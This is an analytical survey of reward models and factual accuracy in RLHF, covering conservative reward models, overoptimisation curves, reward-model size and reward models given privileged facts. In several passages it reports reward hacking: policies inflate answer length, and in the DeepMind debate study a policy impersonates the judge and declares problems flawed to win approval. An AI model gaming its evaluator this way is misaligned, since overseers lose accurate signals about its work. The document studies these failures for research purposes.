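FActScore supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so some of the gain over SFT may come from learning what FActScore rates as true. Both reward models had that advantage, so it explains the difference between them less well. A more serious alternative is that the conservative reward model trained on answers in nearly the same style as the policy's, and reward models are generally more accurate on text that resembles their training data. Kang and colleagues found that the standard model's overestimates grew as subjects became less familiar.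 This supports their explanation, because a difference in style should affect familiar subjects too. A cleaner test would keep GPT-3.5's text and vary only the share of unfamiliar facts that are true.

The method also needs fewer FActScore labels. Each reward model was trained on 10,000 scores, but reinforcement learning needs far more, and Kang and colleagues considered FActScore too slow and expensive to score every answer.

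### What caution cannot supply

A conservative reward model contains no more factual knowledge than a standard one built on the same base model. Given two unfamiliar claims, one true and one false, it tends to score both low, and the policy learns to leave both out.

Some of the sample answers show the drawback of training with the conservative reward model. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model named a town, two characters and the actresses who played them. The policy trained with that reward model wrote only that the film was about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog. The policy mentioned puppets but wrongly called the show a series of short films.

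On average, conservative training did not reduce the number of true facts compared with SFT. However, the SFT model had learned from the first sentence of each subject's Wikipedia entry, so its answers were already short. A page-long biography contains more true but unfamiliar details that conservative training could remove.

Reinforcement learning can make a policy state more true facts, but only facts it can already sometimes produce. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding correct answers improved models' recall on questions outside the training set. The method worked poorly where initial accuracy was close to zero, because correct answers came up too rarely to reinforce.

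In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu tried to keep the benefit of caution without losing detail. They sampled eight answers per question from the base model, split them into claims, and checked each claim against Wikipedia. They used the supported and refuted claims to train a reward model for truthfulness, much as in the conservative recipe. They also used the supported claims as a checklist of facts that a good answer should include.

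The checklist matters because Li and colleagues' truthfulness reward is an average over claims. An answer with one certain claim scores 1, while an answer with ten claims that each score 0.9 gets only 0.9, so the average alone favours saying very little. But if the checklist has ten items, the one-claim answer covers at most a tenth of it. They report that this combination balanced accuracy and coverage better than rewards based on FActScore, which raised accuracy but reduced coverage. Every item on the checklist came from the base model's answers, so this method doesn't add knowledge either.

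Amatya and colleagues give a reason to treat all of these gains cautiously. They trained their five methods on the same base model and compared them on two sets of short questions and two sets of long-answer prompts. No method significantly improved on the base model, apart from two results on long answers. The five methods did not include the conservative recipe or Baidu's method. The team also found that metrics such as FActScore count supported claims even when they are irrelevant to the question. Removing those claims lowered measured accuracy by 4 to 15 percentage points for the methods that answered at length.

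### When the questions get harder

A default learned from one mix of right and wrong answers can fail when the mix changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports a case of this in mathematics. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a judge that their company, FuturixAI, had built on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge reads a problem and an answer, without the answer key, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

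They wanted these probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be correct. They therefore adjusted the judge's raw probability p with the formula

r = σ( a · log( p / (1 − p) ) + b ),

and chose a and b to fit 1,024 labelled answers that four other models had written to problems of mixed difficulty. The fit gave a = 1.04 and b = −0.56, which turns a raw score of 0.50 into 0.36.

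Agnihotri and Kapoor then used the judge to train a much smaller policy, Qwen3-1.7B. On the full set of 5,584 training problems, the judge scored slightly too low, averaging 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. The policy's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% it reached when trained with the answer key.

A second run used only the 1,758 problems that the policy mostly failed. The judge's mean probability of correctness was 0.28, while the true accuracy was 0.17. The policy scored 74.1% on the test, compared with 75.3% when trained on the same problems with the answer key. With one run of each, that difference is within the noise.

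Differences in the proportion of correct answers can explain the direction of both errors. In the calibration data, 36% of answers were correct. The policy did better than that on the full training set and worse on the hard problems, so a correction fitted to the calibration data would give scores that were too low on the full set and too high on the hard problems. If the judge separated right from wrong answers equally well in the calibration data and on the hard problems, Bayes' rule implies that a hard answer scored 0.50 had about a 27% chance of being correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting a and b on about 100 labelled hard answers but have not tested this.

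Refitting would change the scores but not how the answers rank, so it can't replace missing knowledge. Of the answers that the judge scored above 0.9, only 76% were correct on graduate-level science questions and 74% on programming problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute these errors to limits in what a model of this size knows and in what it can tell about code without running it.

Overconfidence probably did less damage here than in the biographies because Agnihotri and Kapoor used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. An error that raises every score in the group by the same amount therefore cancels out. In a biography, the policy can either make an unfamiliar claim or leave it out, so overestimating the claim changes which choice scores higher.

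In mathematics, a smaller gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers can still hurt. On the hard problems, correct answers earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, whereas scoring by the answer key would have given 1 and 0. Part of this narrowing was deliberate, because the reward in that run also gave partial credit for correct early steps.

### False claims that the reward never scores

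Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and training often rewards only the final answer. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models with GRPO on TriviaQA and on questions about a collection of stories and articles, and rewarded answers that matched the known ones. Even when the final answer was correct, 27% to 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false claim, depending on the model and dataset, and the reward reinforced those sentences along with the answer.

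Atmakuru and Goyal measured the effect by turning each false claim into a multiple-choice question and recording how often the model picked the claim before and after the training step that reinforced it. This rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false claims that the models made about questions outside the training set. Picking a claim from a list is easier than writing it unaided, but the probability of the model writing the claim also rose sharply after the training step.

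Models often made a false claim and then retracted it, but they memorised these claims about as strongly as the ones they did not retract. A small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, reduced the effect by only about half a point.

The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, and Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that GRPO's scaling is the reason. Their version divides each answer's advantage over the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer gets a weight of 2.65. If seven of the eight are correct, each gets 0.38. A false claim in the only correct answer to a hard question is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly as one in a correct answer to an easy question.

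The answer key in these experiments was reliable about the final answer. When that answer was right, the key rewarded the claims leading to it as if they were true, as a reward model that defaults to "true" would. Scoring every claim separately would remove that default, but Atmakuru and Goyal warn that penalising every false statement could also suppress the trial and error that makes written reasoning useful.

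Atmakuru and Goyal's results also raise a problem for conservative reward models, which rely on a model's false claims being unfamiliar to it. When they replaced one of the options with "None of the above", models chose that answer 7.23 percentage points less often after training had reinforced a false claim. A reward model built on such a checkpoint might treat the claim as a familiar fact and score it highly. They did not train reward models from their checkpoints, so the size of this risk is unknown.

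## How reward-model size affects the trained policy

Making a reward model conservative reduces the harm it does with claims it can't check, but doesn't help it check more of them. One way to widen its knowledge is to build it on a larger pretrained model, which has usually stored more facts and reasons better. Early RLHF projects often used reward models smaller than the policies they trained. OpenAI, for example, trained its largest InstructGPT policy, with 175 billion parameters, against a reward model with 6 billion.

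In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI used a single 6B reward model for policies of every size. The reward model has to score every answer the policy writes during training, so a small one saves a lot of computation. OpenAI also found that training a 175B reward model could be unstable, and it needed the reward model's weights to initialize PPO's value function, a separate model that estimates how much reward an unfinished answer will go on to earn. In preliminary tests, 6B reward models trained reliably and led to equally strong policies.

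Reward models of this size predicted their own labellers' choices 72.4% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another. A reward model can exceed that rate. If two labellers each side with the majority 84% of the time, independently of each other, they will agree in about 73% of cases, but a reward model that always picked the majority's choice would match either of them 84% of the time. If the real labellers disagreed in this way, a better reward model could have scored higher.

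The usual advice changed within a year or so. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that reward models at least as large as the policy are often more effective because they judge its answers better, but it warns that large ones overfit easily. Sun and colleagues applied the same idea to image models, training reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

### Over-optimisation curves

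Measuring the effect of size with human labels is expensive, because every trained policy needs many new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with InstructGPT's 6B reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. A 1.2B policy generated pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs by marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised the policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

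They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n changes no weights, but choosing among more answers still moves the output away from what the policy would normally write. The distance has an exact formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

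Choosing among 10 answers gives a KL divergence of 1.4, and choosing among 1,000 gives 5.9. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, two simple curves fitted the gold scores well:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty's weight. Roughly, α sets how fast optimisation initially improves the answers, and β sets how fast that improvement shrinks.

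For best-of-n, α and β change smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count, and β falls as the proxy grows. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fits every proxy size, so only β changes, and it also falls as the proxy grows.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β), so for the same α, a smaller β makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger d. As an invented example, suppose α is 1 for two proxies, and β is 0.5 for the small one and 0.25 for the large one. The gold score then peaks at 0.5 when d = 1 for the small proxy, and at 1 when d = 2 for the large one.

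- With the small proxy, the peak is at d = 1, which corresponds to choosing among about 6 answers. The gold score there is 0.5.
- With the large proxy, the peak is at d = 2, or about 147 answers, and the gold score is 1.

If a developer used the small proxy to choose among 147 answers, the gold score would be 2 × (1 − 0.5 × 2), which is zero. The chosen answers would be no better on average than the policy's first attempt, whereas choosing among the same number with the large proxy would give that proxy's highest gold score.

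In reinforcement learning, the location of the peak is even more sensitive to β. Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gold score there is β·d. With α again at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its gold score from 1.36 to 1.79. These numbers are also invented, and Gao and colleagues caution that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy. They tested the best-of-n formula more strictly, choosing it from experiments with up to 1,000 answers and then finding that it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

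### Why a larger proxy lasts longer

Gao and colleagues trace the loss to two causes, the first of which is ordinary noise. If a proxy's score equals the gold score plus a random error, picking the highest-scoring answer favors answers whose errors raised their scores, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy's. Under standard assumptions about the noise, though, the gold score never falls. It falls only if the relationship between the two scores breaks down, which they think happens mainly when the policy's answers stop resembling the text the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. They associate the noise with α and the breakdown with β. On that reading, the fall in β means that larger reward models are more reliable on unfamiliar text.

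In one example, a proxy of 12 million parameters chose among the 1.2B policy's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers it picked "A sponge", which the proxy scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. From 100 answers it picked one about a tornado full of sharp debris, which the proxy scored higher, at 0.90, and the gold model lower, at −0.34. From 30,000 answers it picked a pothole, described as a structural weakness that lets in water and damages passing vehicles, and the gold model scored this slightly above the sponge.

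One weakness of the design is that the gold model is itself a 6B reward model with limited capacity, and the experiment counts its mistakes as correct. The curves therefore measure how well a smaller reward model imitates the gold model when a policy is optimized against the smaller one. They can't show how either model compares with careful people, or reveal errors that both models share.

Increasing the reward model's size also didn't help with fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, when proxy reward models of every size performed close to chance. With more comparisons, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times was no better than training on them once, but training on 8,000 different comparisons helped considerably.

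A KL penalty also could not replace a better reward model. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point the gold score was the same with or without it, so the effect resembled ending training early. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result depends on their training settings.

### Larger reward models in practice

Later tests used answer keys and public benchmarks instead of a gold model. Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, trained reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data and used each to train the same 9B policy with PPO. The table gives the policy's scores from training runs that sampled four answers per prompt. MATH and GSM8K test mathematics, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

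| Test | SFT only | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 48.2 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| GPQA | 27.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.0 | 24.0 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K | 85.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| MMLU | 71.4 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| Average | 50.7 | 52.3 | 53.5 |

The larger reward model raised the average gain from 1.6 points to 2.8. With 16 answers per prompt, the smaller one nearly caught up, averaging 53.0 against the larger one's 53.6. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the policy trained with the smaller reward model was clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one had learned the noise in the human preferences, which is the overfitting the survey warned about.

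The trained policies gained much less than best-of-n sampling with the same reward models. A reward model can evidently recognise better answers than PPO teaches the policy to write, so some of the benefit of a larger reward model is lost in training.

The benefit of RLHF also shrank as the policy grew. With the 32B reward model, the average gain on MATH, LiveCodeBench and GPQA fell from 4.4% for a 9B policy to 1.9% for a 200B policy. A large policy has less left to learn from the same training, and being larger than its reward model may also limit its gains. That size difference can't be the whole explanation, because gains also shrank with a 200B reward model, and no policy in the study was larger than 200B. But the reward model's relative size still fell in that case, from about 22 times the policy's size to equal size.

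Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tested a wider range of sizes in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They trained reward models from four versions of Qwen2.5, with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, on the same 82,000 preference pairs. Static accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of the test by Malik and colleagues, rose steadily with size from 92.0% to 95.2%, so the largest model made about 40% fewer errors than the smallest.

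The team then used the reward models to train a 7B reasoning model. They scored the result on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests on which a judge compares models' answers, with and without a correction for length and formatting. Training with the 72B reward model gave the best corrected scores. With the 7B reward model, the correction removed a substantial part of the apparent improvement. The training curves showed that the policy had been raising its reward by writing longer answers. Length stayed much steadier with the 72B reward model.

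Training with the smallest reward model was also less stable. Changing how the loss averaged over long answers and capping extreme rewards extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. An 8B policy trained against the 72B reward model did equally well or slightly better without these measures or the KL penalty. This seems to confirm what Gao and colleagues inferred from β, since a KL penalty is less needed when the reward model stays accurate on unfamiliar answers.

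On AIME25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the policy trained with the 72B reward model scored about 3% higher than the one trained with the 7B, or roughly one more problem. On programming tests the two policies scored within 1% of each other. The larger reward model may simply have done less damage to the policy's existing mathematical skill, and better grading of mathematics probably does not explain the AIME25 gain. Wang and colleagues removed mathematical prompts from their RLHF data because including them had lowered AIME25 scores by 2%, even though rule-based checks would take over later in training. If the comparison of sizes used the same prompts, neither reward model graded any mathematics.

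### Ability or lead

A larger reward model judges answers better than a smaller one, and it is also further ahead of the policy it trains, or less far behind. Developers need to know whether its ability or its lead over the policy protects against reward hacking. If ability protects, a good reward model stays useful as policies grow, but if the lead does, every stronger policy needs a stronger reward model. There would then be no model strong enough to judge a policy that is itself the strongest model.

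Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind support the second view in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where they argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a judge supplies the reward. They trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge read each solution without the answer key and voted eight times on whether it was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes, and the judge stayed fixed throughout training.

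Flash Lite could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. The same policy reached 77.3% when trained with the answer key. The judge's verdicts also became less accurate. The policy had learned to write confidently, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments made to look like the judge's own. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Over the run, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

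Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge further by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster. This result fits their account and the other one equally well, because the change both lowered the judge's ability and put it further behind the policy. They didn't test a judge stronger than the policy.

Separating the two explanations requires pairings in which the judge's lead over the policy is similar but its ability differs. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) makes this comparison with 12 pairings of small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems after supervised fine-tuning. The judges came from several model families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.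 Each judge received the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and was asked whether the final answer was right. The reward was based on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No". The policies were trained with GRPO and no KL penalty.

Wang rated each judge by its AUC on the starting policy's answers. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. To measure the depth of hacking, Wang compared the share of wrong answers the judge accepted before training with the share it accepted in steps 101 to 150:

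fooled fraction = (later share − initial share) / (1 − initial share).

For example, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 16% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers at the start and 47% later. This rate rose by 31 points out of a possible 84, which gives a fooled fraction of 0.37. The table shows the eight pairings in which four judges were each used to train both policies.

| Judge | AUC, 0.5B policy | Fooled fraction, 0.5B policy | AUC, 1.5B policy | Fooled fraction, 1.5B policy |
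|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.41 |

Over all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to have a lower fooled fraction (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Even the best judge accepted errors that a careful reader would catch. For example, it accepted a solution that correctly found that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

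The training taught the policies little mathematics. No pairing of judge and policy raised average test accuracy by more than 4 points, although the judges' approval rate rose wherever Wang recorded it. With the 3B Qwen judge, approval of the 0.5B policy's test answers rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. To test whether the judges caused the poor results, Wang repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The 1.5B policy then gained 5.4 points, so its earlier lack of progress can be attributed to the judges. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from zero, so the training recipe may have been the problem for that policy.

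Two comparisons that Wang specified in advance bear on the dispute. In both, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was fooled sooner. In the first, the 3B judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy, both in parameters and in measured skill. If the lead were decisive, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to reach a fooled fraction of one half, but it took about 26 steps, while the 7B judge took about 90.

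Even so, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. The study defines a judge's lead as

logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

Because there are only two policies, the second term takes only two values, so lead and ability rise and fall together across most of the pairings. The correlation with the fooled fraction was −0.30 for lead and −0.69 for AUC. The interval for the difference between these correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, which just includes zero, so the two could be equal.

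The judges' measured ability also depends partly on the policy. Each of the four judges in the table had a lower AUC on the 1.5B policy's answers than on the 0.5B policy's. Song and colleagues similarly found that a stronger policy's errors are harder to detect. Measured ability therefore already includes part of the gap. Yet in three of the four cases, the fooled fraction was slightly or clearly lower for the 1.5B policy.

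Gao and colleagues had found a similar pattern with reward models. They optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same small proxy and expected the larger policy to exploit it sooner. The larger policy gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. A repeat with a 3B proxy gave a similar result. They warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and that the pattern may not hold for more capable ones. The far more capable policy in the DeepMind experiment, which impersonated the judge, could be an early example of the pattern failing.

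The two studies from 2026 therefore disagree less than their claims suggest. In 11 of Wang's 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy, whereas the DeepMind judge was weaker than the policy it scored. Wang did pair the 1.5B policy with a smaller judge, Qwen3-0.6B, and found no sign that the gap mattered, but that judge solved 58.5% of the problems, nearly as many as the policy. When the judge is at least equal to the policy, the evidence suggests that the judge's ability matters more than its lead over the policy. No study has tested what happens when the policy is far stronger than the judge while holding the judge's ability constant.

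Wang's evidence is also thin. Each pairing had only two to four runs, the judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning, and Wang chose the fooled fraction in steps 101 to 150 as a measure after seeing some of the results. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Wang's direction.

The comparison between model families may be the most useful result for a developer choosing a judge. Within each family, the larger judge was fooled less, but parameter count was a poor guide across families. Among judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters that trained the 0.5B policy, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. Ranking them by AUC (0.89, 0.84 and 0.83) gives the same order. Testing a judge on a few thousand of the policy's own answers with known labels can therefore be more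 informative than knowing its size. Wang also cites an unpublished study of creative writing in which reward-model size mattered most, even when the reward model was far larger than the policy.

A judge can also become harder to fool without being larger if it has better material to work with. In their main experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained the policy to play a second role as a critic, which wrote up to 150 words arguing that a solution was wrong. The judge read this criticism before voting. Its verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held near that level, even though the judge and its initial distance from the policy were the same as before.

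### Size and factual recall

Almost all of this evidence concerns mathematics, programming or general quality. The results may differ for factual recall, because a judge can check a sum using only the problem, but to check a date of birth it must already have the date stored.

Larger models store more facts, so a larger reward model should recognise more of a small policy's false claims. But even the best model in the factual test by Song and colleagues lacked more than half of the answers. Suppose a policy makes 100 claims, of which a reward model of its own size can check 30 and a much larger one can check 50. The larger model still has to give the other 50 a default score, and the policy can exploit them if that score is too high.

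The closest thing to a factual test in these studies is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that depends heavily on what the policy learned in pretraining. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, it was the only benchmark in the table on which the policy scored lower with the larger reward model. With PPO and 16 answers per prompt, the policy scored 71.1 after training with the 9B reward model and 69.4 with the 32B one, compared with 71.4 before RLHF. With GRPO, the scores were 72.2 and 71.4. These differences are small, and MMLU tests the policy, so it doesn't show whether the reward model could spot a false date. Still, the results don't support the idea that gains in reasoning carry over to facts.

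A direct test would be to train reward models of several sizes on the same honesty-first labels, use each to train a copy of the same policy, and count the policies' false claims about well-known and obscure subjects separately. If larger reward models help because they store more knowledge, false claims should fall most on subjects that the larger model has learned about and the smaller one hasn't, and should not fall on subjects that neither has learned about.

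Reward-model size may matter less when the prompt contains the relevant facts, because the reward model can compare the output with the prompt without having stored those facts. OpenAI's InstructGPT policies made up facts less often than GPT-3 on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, although their reward model had only 6 billion parameters. The policies had also undergone supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison does not isolate the reward model's contribution.

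## Showing the reward model facts that the policy does not see

A reward model needs to store fewer facts if its input contains the relevant ones. Developers can therefore give it privileged information, meaning facts that they withhold from the policy. Examples are a caption written by someone who saw the image, the passage a question is based on, or a reference answer. The policy still has to answer from the prompt alone, because users will not supply captions with their photographs.

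Sun and colleagues applied this idea to image models in September 2023 and called the method Factually Augmented RLHF.

### How the method works

The policies were versions of LLaVA, an open model that joins an image encoder to a language model. The original LLaVA learned to discuss images by training on about 150,000 synthetic conversations, while some text-only instruction datasets have more than 100 million examples. Its language model therefore had far more training in relating text to text than text to images.

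To collect 10,000 preferences, Sun and colleagues took conversations held out of fine-tuning and had the SFT model write new versions of the last reply. Crowdworkers chose the reply with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if the two tied. The researchers then trained a single reward model on both kinds of choice.

An ordinary reward model for images receives the picture, the user's question and the answer. The augmented one also receives text, placed between the picture and the question. For general questions about photographs from COCO, a large captioned collection, the text is five captions written by people. For questions from A-OKVQA, a multiple-choice set that requires outside knowledge, it is three rationales for the right answer.

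The preference labels stay the same. With I for the image, c for the added text and x for the question, the loss becomes

loss = −log σ( r(I, c, x, chosen) − r(I, c, x, rejected) ).

The reward model receives the added text both during training and when it scores the policy's answers. If captions appeared only during scoring, the reward model would not have learned how they should affect a score. When the training pairs include captions, the reward model can lower its loss by comparing answers with them whenever the rejected answer contradicts one. It can then compare two pieces of text, which is easier than judging the answer against the pixels.

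Suppose the picture of the parked motorcycle had been a training image, with captions such as "A motorcycle parked at the side of a road". The question is again about the rider's gender. The policy sometimes answers "The rider is a man" and sometimes "Nobody is riding the motorcycle". The scores below are invented.

- The ordinary reward model has only the picture to go by. If it can't reliably detect the empty seat, it may favour the more direct reply and score the false answer 0.9 and the true one 0.4. That is a 62% preference for the false answer. With the KL weight of 0.1 that Sun and colleagues used, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the false answer over the true one by about 150.
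- The augmented reward model can also read that the motorcycle is parked, in five captions that mention no rider. It might score the false answer −0.6 and the true one 1.1, an 85% preference for the true answer.

The policy receives the second pair of scores but not the captions. Over many pictures, it can learn to connect what its image encoder detects in an empty seat with the reply that nobody is there. If the encoder doesn't detect the empty seat, the captions can't make up for that, and the policy can at best learn to answer such questions cautiously.

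After training, the policy learned something in between. It no longer guessed the rider's gender, but it still referred to a rider. It replied that the picture showed only a parked motorcycle and did not reveal the rider's gender, then added that the rider could be a man, a woman or a non-binary person.

### Rewards for right choices and penalties for length

Sun and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on about 72,000 questions. Of these, 50,000 came from LLaVA's synthetic conversations, 12,000 were multiple-choice questions from A-OKVQA, and 10,000 were yes-or-no questions from the VQA-v2 dataset. The team used only the first question of each LLaVA conversation because later turns might already contain hallucinations.

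The last two groups have answer keys, so the method adds a rule-based reward to the reward model's score. The paper calls this reward a correctness penalty, but a right answer adds 2 points and a wrong or irrelevant one adds nothing. An unfinished answer loses 8 points.

The method also changes the reward according to length, because the team had noticed that RLHF made answers longer and that longer answers contained more hallucinations. The change is

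k × (tokens in the answer) / 896,

where 896 is the maximum length. The constant k is −10 for general questions and −40 for requests for a detailed description. For questions that call for complex reasoning it is +2.5, which makes it a small bonus for length. A hundred extra tokens therefore cost 1.1 points in a general answer and 4.5 points in a description. If these amounts are on the same scale as the reward model's scores, the reward model would have to be 99% sure that people prefer the longer description before the extra hundred tokens paid off.

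### Results for a 7B policy

Sun and colleagues built a test, MMHal-Bench, to measure hallucination in open-ended answers. It has 96 questions about pictures, 12 in each of eight categories such as counting, comparing objects, and describing a whole scene. The team chose questions on which the original 13B LLaVA hallucinated. GPT-4, which could not see images at the time, graded the answers using a list of the objects in each picture and a reference answer written by a person. An answer with a hallucination gets 0 to 2 points, depending on how informative it is, and one without gets 3 to 6.

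Of the other tests, LLaVA-Bench compares the general quality of a model's answers with that of GPT-4's, MMBench has multiple-choice questions about images, and POPE has questions about whether particular objects are present. The table shows how a 7B policy scored after each kind of training.

| Training | Reward model | MMBench | POPE | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | none | 52.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 | 1.8 |
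| Ordinary RLHF | 7B | 50.8 | 82.7 | 87.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 13B | 48.9 | 82.7 | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Factually Augmented RLHF | 13B | 51.4 | 81.5 | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Replacing the 7B reward model with the 13B one raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 5.6 points and left the MMHal-Bench score unchanged. RLHF with facts shown to the reward model added only 0.7 points on LLaVA-Bench, but it was the only kind of RLHF that raised this SFT model's MMHal-Bench score. Sun and colleagues explain that under ordinary RLHF the policy earned reward by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones.

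The table seems to show that facts did what size could not. That reading has several problems.

### Did the facts cause the improvement?

In the comparison of sizes, the 13B reward model also took in pictures at a higher resolution. PPO's value function started from the reward model, so it grew to 13B as well. If anything, this makes the flat MMHal-Bench score more striking, since neither a larger language model nor higher resolution raised it.

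The factual version differed from ordinary RLHF in more than its captions. Sun and colleagues describe the answer-key reward as part of Factually Augmented RLHF, and they introduce the length penalty in the same place. Their appendix gives the size of each term but doesn't list which runs used them. If only the factual run had the length penalty, that could explain much of the difference, because the team blames ordinary RLHF's poor result on long answers, and a length penalty would discourage those even without added facts.

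The improvement is also small. The factual version scores 2.05 in the detailed results, which is 0.2 to 0.3 points above a score that rounds to 1.8. If the difference between two models' ratings on the same question has a standard deviation of about 2 points, the standard error over 96 questions is 0.2, and chance alone could produce a gap of this size. What appears to be the same model, the original 7B LLaVA, also scores 1.3 in the ablation but 1.55 in the detailed results, a discrepancy about as large as the improvement.

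The share of answers with a hallucination did not fall either. For the 7B model, it was 67% after SFT and 68% after Factually Augmented RLHF, a difference of about one answer in 96. For the 13B model, it rose from 55% to 57%. The average rating still rose because GPT-4 rated the answers as more informative. The 7B model gained a total of 28 rating points over the 96 questions, including 12 points on the 12 questions that compare objects. It lost 3 points on questions about objects that are not in the picture, the category that the motorcycle's rider would belong to. The 13B model improved on questions about missing objects and got worse on comparisons, so neither change looks like a stable effect of the method.

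This does not rule out a benefit over ordinary RLHF, because the paper gives no hallucination rates for the ordinary runs. Their longer answers may have contained hallucinations more often than the SFT model's did. If so, the factual version prevented an increase but did not reduce the SFT model's rate. Either way, the paper's claim that the method "effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs" is too strong.

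Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can do well on MMHal-Bench. An uninformative reply that makes no false claim gets 3 points, so a model that declined every question would average 3.0, above the 2.53 of the best model they tested. But evasion probably didn't raise the 7B score. GPT-4's instructions do not count an evasive reply as a hallucination, so if the model had become more evasive in general, its hallucination rate should have fallen.

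POPE gives clearer evidence of increased caution. The fall from 82.7 to 81.5 is in the F1 score, which combines how many of the present objects a model finds with how often it is right when it answers yes. Average accuracy barely changed, from 83.1% before RLHF to 82.9% after, but the share of yes answers fell from 47.1% to 41.8%. If half of the questions concern objects that are in the picture, as the reported scores imply, the share of absent objects the model wrongly claimed to see fell from about 14% to 9%, while the share of present objects it missed rose from about 20% to 25%. The policy could have learned this caution from the captions or from the answer keys for 10,000 yes-or-no questions.

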